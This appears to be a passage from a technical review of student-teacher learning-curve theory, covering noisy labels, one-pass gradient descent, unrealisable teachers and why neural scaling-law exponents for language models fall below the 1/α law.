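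These results settle which of the annealed predictions hold. The annealed classification by Amari and colleagues predicts a 1/√t learning curve for every deterministic machine with noisy labels. The replica calculation gives the same rate for input noise, provided error is measured as disagreement with the clean teacher, but gives 1/α for flipped labels.

### Students that minimise training mistakes

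If the noise level is unknown, one might train the student by choosing the weights that make the fewest training mistakes. Beyond some value of α, no perceptron fits all the noisy labels, and the weights with the fewest mistakes lie in separate regions of weight space. Replica symmetry fails in this range of α, so the simple replica formulas no longer apply.

A rough estimate still gives the rates. Turning the boundary by an angle θ away from the teacher changes the student's answers on about αθ examples per weight. With flipped labels, this adds a number of mistakes proportional to αθ on average, with variation of order √(αθ) due to chance in the training set. The average and the variation are comparable at θ ≈ 1/α. With input noise, labels near the boundary are almost random, so the same turn adds only about αθ²/s mistakes on average. The chance variation matches this smaller average at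 a much larger angle, proportional to α^(−1/3). Statisticians have proved this cube-root rate for a fixed number of weights.

| Noise | Student | Disagreement with clean teacher | Excess error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped labels | Knows the noise level | 1/α | 1/α |
| Flipped labels | Fewest training mistakes (estimate) | 1/α | 1/α |
| Input noise | Knows the noise level | 1/√α | 1/α |
| Input noise | Fewest training mistakes (estimate) | α^(−1/3) | α^(−2/3) |

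Even where the exponent is the same, making the fewest training mistakes isn't the best strategy. Schottky and Krey illustrated this with a perceptron that had 10 weights and 20 training examples, 5 of them with flipped labels. They drew many students at random. Among those that disagreed with exactly one training label, 1,746 disagreed with a flipped label and 1,146 with a correct one, even though there were three times as many correct labels.

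Training at a nonzero temperature therefore helps. For large α, the best temperature for a random student is about 0.6 times the value that matches the noise, while the vote does best at the matching value. Neither temperature has to be set very precisely. Earlier calculations that assumed replica symmetry overestimated the benefit of using the best temperature. Schottky and Krey allowed for replica symmetry breaking and found that, at α = 5 with 27% of labels flipped, students at low temperature did almost as well as those at the best temperature.

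### Using each example once

One-pass gradient descent updates the weights after each example and then discards it. For a linear unit with many inputs, step size η and label noise of variance σ², the average change in error is

$$\frac{d\varepsilon}{d\alpha}=-\eta(2-\eta)\,\varepsilon+\frac{\eta^2\sigma^2}{2}.$$

Without noise, the error falls exponentially, as e^(−η(2−η)α). It falls fastest at η = 1 and does not fall if η is 2 or more. Each update removes a fixed fraction of the remaining error on average, and the updates become smaller as the student approaches the teacher.

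With noise, the updates never become small, and the error stops at

$$\varepsilon_\infty=\frac{\eta\,\sigma^2}{2(2-\eta)}.$$

Least squares reaches exactly this error at α = 2/η. A student with η = 0.05 therefore ends up no better than least squares with 40 examples per weight, however much data it trains on. This is because each update partly overwrites what the student learned from earlier examples.

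Networks with hidden units behave similarly once they have specialised. *Dynamics of stochastic gradient descent for two-layer neural networks* shows that without label noise their error goes to zero if the student has at least as many units as the teacher. The step size must again be small enough. In *The Role of the Learning Rate in Layered Neural Networks*, Citton, Richert and Biehl found that the weights of a ReLU network with two hidden units grow without limit above η ≈ 1.26. Just below this value, the error rises for a while before it falls.

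With noisy labels and a small fixed step, a student with K error-function units and a matching teacher stops at

$$\varepsilon_\infty=\frac{\eta\,\sigma^2K}{2\pi\sqrt3}\approx0.092\,\eta\sigma^2K.$$

Here the output is the plain sum of the hidden units. If the sum is divided by √K, the factor K disappears.

Milanesio, Ingrosso and Osella (2026), in *An Analytical Theory of Auxiliary Learning*, extended the result to any activation function. With the factor of one half in the error, their formula is

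$$\varepsilon_\infty=\frac{\eta\,\sigma^2K}{4}\,\langle g'^2\rangle,$$

where ⟨g′²⟩ is again the mean squared slope. The floor per hidden unit is 0.25ησ² for linear units, 0.125ησ² for ReLU and 0.092ησ² for the error function. The formula keeps only the leading term in η, and it agreed with their simulations for steps up to about 0.01.

At equilibrium, equipartition made the error near the teacher the same for all three activation functions. But gradient descent multiplies the label noise by the slope of the activation function when it updates the weights, so steeper directions also receive more noise. The weights end up with the same variance, ησ²/2, in every direction, so steeper directions contribute more error.

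For a single hidden unit, the speed of learning near the teacher is also proportional to η⟨g′²⟩. If step sizes are chosen so that different activation functions learn equally fast, their floors are the same, so the error function's lower floor doesn't make it a better choice.

With M teacher units and L surplus student units, the floor rises to

$$\varepsilon_\infty=\frac{\eta\,\sigma^2}{2\pi}\left(L+\frac{M}{\sqrt3}\right)$$

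for the error function. An extra unit costs √3 times as much as a useful one because its weights stay near zero, where the error function is steepest. If training also adjusts the output weights, several student units can share one teacher unit and average out their errors. For a teacher with one error-function unit, the floor then falls as 1/K. In experiments with ReLU and linear networks it stayed constant as K grew.

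A fixed step size also keeps a perceptron's error from falling to zero when some labels are wrong. The classic perceptron rule adds or subtracts the input after each mistake. With clean labels, the weight vector keeps growing, so each correction turns it by a smaller angle, and the error falls as 0.28/α^(1/3). Inoue and colleagues found that when a small fraction f of the labels are flipped, the vector stops growing and its disagreement with the clean teacher settles at 2√f/π, which is 6.4% when 1% of the labels are flipped.

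### Shrinking the step

For the linear unit, choosing the η that reduces the error fastest at every moment gives η ≈ 1/α at large α, and the error becomes

$$\varepsilon\approx\frac{\sigma^2}{2\alpha}.$$

This is the least-squares result, constant included, although the student has used each example only once. More generally, a step of c/α gives

$$\varepsilon\approx\frac{c^2}{2c-1}\cdot\frac{\sigma^2}{2\alpha}$$

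if c is above ½. Below ½, the step shrinks too fast for the student to correct its early mistakes, and the error falls only as α^(−2c).

Hidden units make c harder to choose, because the best value depends on the curvature of the error in each direction. In a network of error-function units, most directions have a curvature of only 0.049, so a step of cN/P restores the 1/α law only if c is above about 10. With c = 2.7, the best value for a single unit, the error in these directions falls roughly as α^(−0.27). Someone measuring that curve could easily attribute the slow decay to the task when it is due to a badly chosen schedule.

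Another option is to use a smaller fixed step in larger networks. In *Phase diagram of Stochastic Gradient Descent in high-dimensional two-layer neural networks*, Veiga, Stephan and colleagues scale the step as N^(−κ), where N is the input dimension. The floor then vanishes as N grows, but with a fixed number of hidden units, training needs examples in proportion to N^(1+κ) instead of N. A wider hidden layer has the same effect in their model, because the outputs of its units are averaged.

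### A teacher the student can't match

A linear student and an error-function teacher with one hidden unit make a simple example. The student can learn the linear part of the teacher's output but not the nonlinear remainder, whose variance is V ≈ 0.015. As on the plateau before specialisation, this remainder acts like label noise, so least squares has an error of

$$\varepsilon=\frac V2+\frac{V}{2(\alpha-1)}.$$

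The error approaches 0.0075, and the excess over this limit falls as 1/α. One-pass gradient descent with a fixed step size levels off at a higher error, V/(2 − η), even though the labels contain no noise.

A student with too few hidden units follows the same form if its best set of weights is isolated and the error is quadratic around it, because the volume argument then applies to the excess error. The form also requires the unlearnable part to stay the same as data accumulate, which it doesn't if the teacher has a long tail of weak features that the student learns one after another.

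The error at which a student levels off depends on how much its activation function differs from the teacher's. Citton, Richert and Biehl, in *On-line Learning Dynamics in Layered Neural Networks with Arbitrary Activation Functions*, calculated one-pass learning curves for two hidden units and very small steps. Students with activation functions similar to ReLU learned a ReLU teacher with small error, while students with the error function or softplus, a smoothed ReLU, levelled off at a higher error. When a GELU student learned from a teacher with the very similar swish function, its overlaps still didn't quite match the teacher's.

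Inoue and colleagues analysed a non-monotonic teacher, for which more data can make the student worse. The teacher answers +1 if its weighted sum y is between 0 and a, or below −a, and −1 otherwise. The student is an ordinary perceptron, which can change its answer only once as y increases.

For a = 2, the best student has exactly the teacher's weights and is wrong whenever |y| exceeds 2, which happens for 4.6% of inputs. Hebb's rule gets there at its usual 1/√α rate, with an error of

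$$\varepsilon\approx0.046+\frac{0.55}{\sqrt\alpha}.$$

The perceptron rule approaches its limit exponentially, but the limit is much worse. Its overlap with the teacher settles at 1 − 2e^(−a²/2) ≈ 0.73, which gives an error of about 28%. Inputs beyond ±2 keep triggering corrections that push the student away from the best weights.

For a = 0.5, the teacher's answer usually has the opposite sign to y, so Hebb's rule turns the student's weight vector towards the reverse of the teacher's. The error is lowest, at 29%, when the overlap is about −0.91. A student that starts from zero weights passes this point after about 12 examples per weight and continues towards −1, where its error is 38%. The rule increases the average agreement between the student's weighted sum and the labels, which for this teacher isn't the same as reducing the number of mistakes.

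**Temperature and approximations.** Seung and colleagues found that raising the training temperature can lower the error on an unrealisable rule. With flipped labels, for example, a student at low temperature fits examples that contradict the best rule it could learn, and some randomness lets it ignore them. Seung and colleagues also found that such rules can have many almost equally good students separated by high barriers. The annealed approximation and the high-temperature limit generally fail for unrealisable rules because they miss such effects of the particular training set.

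Sporre's *Unrealizable Learning in Binary Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, for example, studies perceptrons with weights of ±1, where the teacher has inputs that the student doesn't receive. These hidden inputs act exactly like Gaussian input noise. If the student receives 90% of the inputs, its error can't fall below 10%, and the jump to perfect learning disappears.

The predicted rate at which the error approaches its limit depends on the approximation. In Sporre's high-temperature equation, the excess error falls exponentially. The replica calculation gives (ln α)/α under replica symmetry and ((ln α)/α)² after one step of replica symmetry breaking. Sporre notes that an independent upper bound has the same form as this last result, which makes that result the most credible of the three.

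## Why do large networks often show smaller exponents?

Learning curves measured on large neural networks usually fall much more slowly than 1/α. Under the 1/α law, doubling the data halves the error, but language models typically need about 4 to 12 times as much data to halve the part of their loss that more data can remove. One explanation from student-teacher theory is that a complex teacher has many features of very unequal strength. The error falls slowly while the student is still learning the weaker features, and the 1/α law applies only once it has learned them all.

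### Measured exponents

Studies of large models usually fit the loss on new data with

$$L(P)=L_\infty+\frac{B}{P^{\nu}}.$$

For a language model, P is the number of tokens, the words and word fragments that the model learns to predict. L_∞ is the irreducible loss, which no amount of data removes, and ν is the data exponent. The 1/α law corresponds to ν = 1.

In early measurements, Hestness and colleagues found low exponents, from 0.07 to 0.35, across translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition, according to Viering and Loog's review *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021). Kaplan and colleagues (2020) then fitted language models with a formula that has no irreducible loss, so for a very large model the whole loss is a power of the dataset size. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) included an irreducible loss when they fitted more than 400 models to design the Chinchilla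 model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that their data exponent was 0.28.

Whether a fit includes the irreducible loss makes a big difference. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, warn that leaving it out can easily make an exponent come out more than two times too small. Their own fit to the Chinchilla data shows how. For a very large model it gives

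$$L(P)=1.82+\frac{2144}{P^{0.367}}.$$

Between 1 billion and 100 billion tokens, this loss falls from 2.88 to 2.01. A straight line through those two points on a log-log plot has a slope of only 0.08, because most of the loss at 100 billion tokens is irreducible.

The table includes two results from *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026), in which Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues trained small models on children's stories and on Wikipedia articles.

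| Models and data | Data exponent | Irreducible loss |
|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, original fit | 0.28 | included |
| Chinchilla, refitted by Barkeshli and colleagues | 0.37 | included |
| Chinchilla, separate fit for each model size | 0.3 to 0.6, mean 0.41 | included |
| Two-layer transformers on web text, Barkeshli and colleagues | 0.51 | included |
| Small transformers on TinyStories, Cagnetta and colleagues | about 0.19 | not subtracted |
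| Small transformers on WikiText, Cagnetta and colleagues | about 0.14 | not subtracted |

The last two values are predictions that agreed with the measured curves. They are probably low partly because Cagnetta and colleagues scale the whole loss. Even the highest mean in the table, 0.51, is about half the exponent that the 1/α law predicts.

### Features of unequal strength

*Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks*, by Minh-Toan Nguyen and Jean Barbier, derives small exponents from a teacher with one hidden layer. Its output is

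$$\sum_{i=1}^{K} v_i\,g(y_i), \qquad v_i\propto i^{-b},$$

where yᵢ is the weighted sum of hidden unit i. Each hidden unit is a feature, and vᵢ is its strength. The squared strengths add up to 1, and b is above ½. Labels carry noise of variance σ². The student is Bayes-optimal and knows everything about the teacher except the hidden units' weights.

To see when the student can learn feature i, subtract its best prediction of all the other features from each label. What remains is feature i, the label noise and the student's errors on the other features. Those errors behave like extra noise of variance 2ε, so the problem reduces to learning a single unit from noisy labels. The signal-to-noise ratio is

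$$s_i=\frac{P}{N}\cdot\frac{v_i^2}{\sigma^2+2\varepsilon}.$$

The student's typical overlap R with the feature is the one that maximises

$$s_i\sum_{k\ge3}c_k^2R^k+R+\ln(1-R),$$

where cₖ is again the k-th Hermite coefficient of the activation function. This is the usual balance between fit and volume. The sum starts at k = 3 because the student learns the linear part early and the theory assumes an activation function with no quadratic part. The transition is therefore sudden, as it was for error-function units: a weak feature stays at zero overlap, and above a certain ratio the best overlap jumps to a large value. For a purely cubic activation function with variance 1, the jump occurs at sᵢ ≈ 1.46 and takes R from 0 to about 0.64.

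Features of unequal strength cross the threshold one at a time as the training set grows, whereas equally strong features would cross it together, as in the specialisation transition of a soft committee machine. For b = 1, the tenth feature needs somewhat less than 100 times as much data as the first. The factor would be 100 if the noise level were constant, but the error from the other features acts as noise and shrinks with more data.

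### From thresholds to exponents

Once a feature is well above its threshold, its contribution to the error is

$$\frac{(\sigma^2+2\varepsilon)\,N}{2P},$$

whatever its strength and whatever the activation function. This is equipartition again, applied to the feature's N weights. If the student knows all K features, adding up their contributions and solving for ε gives σ²/(2(α − 1)), the familiar formula for least squares.

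A feature below its threshold contributes its entire variance, which is proportional to vᵢ². If K_c features are learnable, the total error is therefore, up to constant factors,

$$\varepsilon\approx K_c\frac NP+\sum_{i>K_c}v_i^2.$$

The weakest learnable feature has a squared strength of about N/P. Since vᵢ² falls as i^(−2b), this means that

$$K_c\approx\left(\frac PN\right)^{1/(2b)}.$$

The sum over unlearned features is about K_c^(1−2b), which is of the same order as K_cN/P. The error is then simply

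$$\varepsilon\approx K_c\frac NP\approx\left(\frac PN\right)^{\frac1{2b}-1}.$$

More data improves the estimate of each feature the student has already learned, but it also lets the student learn new features, each of which adds N weights to estimate. The effective number of examples per weight, P/(NK_c), therefore grows more slowly than P. Once K_c reaches K, there are no more features to learn, and the error falls as 1/P, as in any regular model.

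When b = 1, the number of learnable features grows as √(P/N), and the error falls as √(N/P). On a log-log plot, the slope is −½ until P is about K²N, or α ≈ K, and −1 afterwards. Wider teachers therefore need more examples per weight before the 1/α law begins. The next table gives the crossover for 100 features, leaving out a constant that depends on the noise and the activation function.

| b | Slope while the student is finding features | Examples per weight at the crossover, K = 100 |
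|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −0.17 | 2.5 |
| 0.75 | −0.33 | 10 |
| 1 | −0.50 | 100 |
| 1.2 | −0.58 | 630 |
| 2 | −0.75 | 1,000,000 |

The fits with an irreducible loss give exponents between 0.28 and 0.51, which would require b between about 0.7 and 1.0. Every exponent between 0 and 1 corresponds to some value of b, so finding such values is not evidence for the theory. Testing it would require an independent measurement of the features' strengths. Nguyen and Barbier point out that word frequencies and the spectra of natural images follow power laws, but they acknowledge that neither directly measures the importance of features.

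### Tests with known teachers

The derivation is heuristic, so Nguyen and Barbier checked it by drawing students from the posterior distribution with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. With 200 inputs and 100 hidden units, the overlaps and errors agreed well with the predictions. However, each run started with the learnable features set to the teacher's values and the others set randomly. The simulations therefore support the predicted error for a given K_c, but they don't test K_c itself.

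Nguyen and Barbier tested ordinary training by using the Adam optimiser to train students on a teacher of the same size, with g(x) = tanh(2x), σ² = 0.01 and b = 1. Students with width close to K_c followed the predicted slope of −½ and then approached −1. Results were similar for b = 1.2, where the predicted slopes were −0.58 and −1. For b = 1, the threshold formula gives a crossover at roughly 600,000 examples, or 30 per weight. This is below the 100 per weight in the table because the labels contain little noise.

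At large P the measured slope became shallower than −1 because roughly the weakest 5% of the features remained unlearned. Nguyen and Barbier couldn't tell whether efficient algorithms in general need more data to find these features or whether their own training procedure was the cause.

At two examples per weight, a student narrower than the teacher generalised better than a full-width student, whose extra units fitted noise. Below the best width, the error fell with student width K_s as K_s^(1−2b), so for b = 1 doubling the width halved the error. Students of the best width had lower errors than full-width students, but their learning curves were flatter while they were still learning features.

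A second hidden layer removes the small exponent in this model. Nguyen and Barbier found that when the teacher has two wide hidden layers, the student learns only the simplest parts of the output until P is about K₁N, where K₁ is the width of the first layer. Beyond this point the error falls as K₁N/P for any choice of output weights. Every second-layer unit depends on the whole first layer, so no first-layer unit is less important than the others, and the student has to learn all K₁N first-layer weights. Unequal output weights alone therefore can't explain the small exponents of deep networks. To produce a small exponent, a deep teacher would presumably need a hierarchy in its early layers too.

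### Inputs of unequal variance

Small exponents can also come from the inputs. The theory so far assumed that inputs vary equally in every direction, but in real data a few directions usually account for most of the variance. Worschech and Rosenow (2025), in *Analyzing Neural Scaling Laws in Two-Layer Networks with Power-Law Data Spectra*, let the variance in direction l fall as

$$\lambda_l\propto\frac1{l^{1+s}}$$

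with s above 0. They trained the student by one-pass gradient descent on noiseless labels. For a linear unit with a small step size η, the error is proportional to

$$\sum_l\lambda_l\,e^{-2\eta\lambda_l\alpha}.$$

Gradient descent learns direction l once ηλ_lα is about 1. With s = 1, the hundredth direction has a ten-thousandth of the variance of the first and so takes 10,000 times as many examples. After α examples per input, the student has learned about α^(1/(1+s)) directions, and the variance of the remaining ones gives

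$$\varepsilon\propto\alpha^{-s/(1+s)}.$$

If 2b = 1 + s, this is the same exponent as for features of unequal strength. Simulations with 1,024 inputs and s = 0.75 followed the predicted curve, whose exponent is 0.43. For the image dataset CIFAR-5m, Worschech and Rosenow estimate that s is about 0.3, which would give an exponent of 0.23.

The power law holds only within a limited range of α. It ends when the student reaches the direction with the least variance, after which the error falls exponentially. The slow decay in this model comes from gradient descent, because N exact labels are enough to determine a linear teacher.

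Worschech and Rosenow found that, in two-layer networks of error-function units, unequal variances also replace the exponential approach to the teacher with a power law. In their example with two hidden units, the plateau before specialisation shortened as the number of distinct variances increased, and eventually disappeared.

### Methods with fixed features

A kernel method is linear regression on a fixed, usually very long, list of features of the input, so training changes only the coefficient of each feature. In Cagnetta and colleagues' summary of the theory, the exponent of a kernel method depends on the kernel's spectrum, which gives the variance of each feature, and on how the target function lines up with that spectrum.

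A rough estimate shows how this works. Suppose that feature i accounts for a share of the target's variance proportional to i^(−w), with w above 1, and that the kernel learns the features in this order. With exact labels, P examples can determine about P coefficients, and the variance in all later features gives an error proportional to P^(−(w−1)). With noisy labels, each coefficient costs about σ²/P to estimate, so only features with more variance than this are worth learning. There are about P^(1/w) of them, and the error falls as

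$$\varepsilon\propto P^{-(1-1/w)}.$$

Both estimates assume that the target's variance doesn't fall off much faster than the kernel's spectrum. The second estimate has the same form as the result of Nguyen and Barbier, with w in place of 2b. In either case, a long tail of weak components produces the small exponent, although a kernel has to fit only one coefficient to learn a new feature, while a network has to fit N weights.

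Cagnetta and colleagues doubt that kernel theory explains much about language models, which learn their own features during training. They expect kernel methods and shallow networks to have much worse exponents on language, because the number of possible contexts grows so fast with their length.

### Exponents from language and from training

Cagnetta and colleagues instead derive the data exponent from two decay rates that they measure in the text. The correlation between two tokens falls as n^(−c), where n is the distance between them, and the remaining uncertainty about the next token falls as n^(−h), where n is the length of the context.

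Estimating a correlation from P tokens leaves an error of about 1/√P, so a model can detect correlations only up to a distance of about P^(1/(2c)). If it quickly learns to use all the context within this distance, its loss falls as

$$P^{-h/(2c)}.$$

For TinyStories, h = 0.325 and c = 0.88, which gives an exponent of 0.185. For WikiText, h = 0.265 and c = 0.94, which gives 0.141. The formula has no adjustable parameters, so its agreement with the measured curves is stronger evidence than a value of b chosen to match an exponent. However, the test covers only short distances, because even the largest training sets made just a few tens of tokens of context usable.

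Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue instead that the exponent should be close to ⅓ almost regardless of the data, because of softmax, the function that turns a model's outputs into probabilities. When the correct distribution is sharply peaked, the gradients shrink as a power of the remaining loss, so the loss falls in inverse proportion to the cube root of training time. In a single pass through the data, training time is roughly proportional to the number of tokens. The Chinchilla estimates of 0.28 and 0.37 are close to ⅓. On this view, models are limited by the number of training steps, and repeating data could help as much as collecting more.

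Barkeshli and colleagues' experiments fit neither account well. They trained two-layer transformers to predict random walks on a random graph with about 8,000 nodes, where neither the graph nor the walks contained any power laws. Counting how often each step occurs would give an excess loss proportional to 1/P, but the transformers' excess loss fell with an average exponent of about 0.75. So a long tail in the data isn't necessary for an exponent below 1, but 0.75 is far from ⅓.

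Barkeshli and colleagues also replaced web text with sequences that kept only the frequencies of neighbouring token pairs. The exponent was 0.55, compared with 0.51 for the original text. Longer context therefore seems to have had little effect on the exponent in these experiments, whereas it determines the exponent in the theory of Cagnetta and colleagues. The comparison is not exact, because the two groups treated the irreducible loss differently and Barkeshli and colleagues used context windows of only 50 to 100 tokens.

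### Comparing real networks with the theory

Real data have no known teacher, so nobody can measure a language model's overlap with the true rule or count the features it has yet to learn. The irreducible loss is also a fitted number. A slope of −½ could therefore come from undiscovered features, unequal input variances or slow optimisation. A model too small for its task also levels off above the irreducible loss, much like a student that can't match its teacher.

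Many earlier large models had too few examples per weight for the 1/α law to apply, but this is less clearly true of current ones. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) gives about 20 tokens per parameter as the Chinchilla recommendation and about 2,000 as current practice for models meant to run with little compute. The 8-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-3 was trained on roughly 1,900 tokens per parameter. In the small classifiers that Müller and colleagues simulated, the 1/α law began to hold at about 28 examples per parameter. Neighbouring tokens are far from independent, however, so a token provides less information than an example does in the theory.

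Nguyen and Barbier's model gives another reason why 2,000 tokens per parameter might not be enough. The crossover to the 1/α law is at about K^(2b−1) examples per weight, again leaving out the constant. For K = 10,000 features, that is 250 if b = 0.8 and 10,000 if b = 1. Whether 2,000 is enough therefore depends on quantities that nobody has measured for a language model.

The exponents also depend on how the models are trained and how the fit treats model size. Hoffmann and colleagues' formula adds separate terms for limited data and limited model size, so it predicts that extra data lowers the loss by the same amount whatever the model's size. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this on models with 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters that made several passes over a small dataset. Larger models benefited more from extra data, and the additive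 formula fitted poorly. Kim and colleagues trained models on a fixed set of 200 million tokens with weight decay up to about 30 times the usual strength. The excess loss then fell almost in inverse proportion to the number of parameters, with an exponent of 1.02, compared with 0.34 in Hoffmann and colleagues' Chinchilla fit.

Some learning curves aren't power laws. Viering and Loog concluded that no single formula fits them all, although a power law with an irreducible error often works well. In one study they review, of decision trees on 121 datasets, an exponential gave the best fit in 64 cases and a power law in only 13. They also criticised early work on deep networks for not comparing power laws with alternatives. Barkeshli and colleagues have since made that comparison for transformers. In their fits against dataset size, power laws had squared errors at least 50 times smaller than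 the best exponentials did.

More data can even make a model worse. In *LCDB 1.1*, Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025) measured learning curves for a wide range of methods on 265 datasets. About 14% of the curves either rose significantly at some point or failed to show steadily diminishing returns. For multilayer perceptrons, the figure was 28%. One known cause is a peak in the error when the number of examples is close to the number of inputs, where the least-squares formula σ²/(2(α − 1)) diverges. The datasets are small tables typical of business and medicine, and each curve was sampled at many training set sizes. Studies of large models usually have far fewer points per curve, so they could miss such irregularities.
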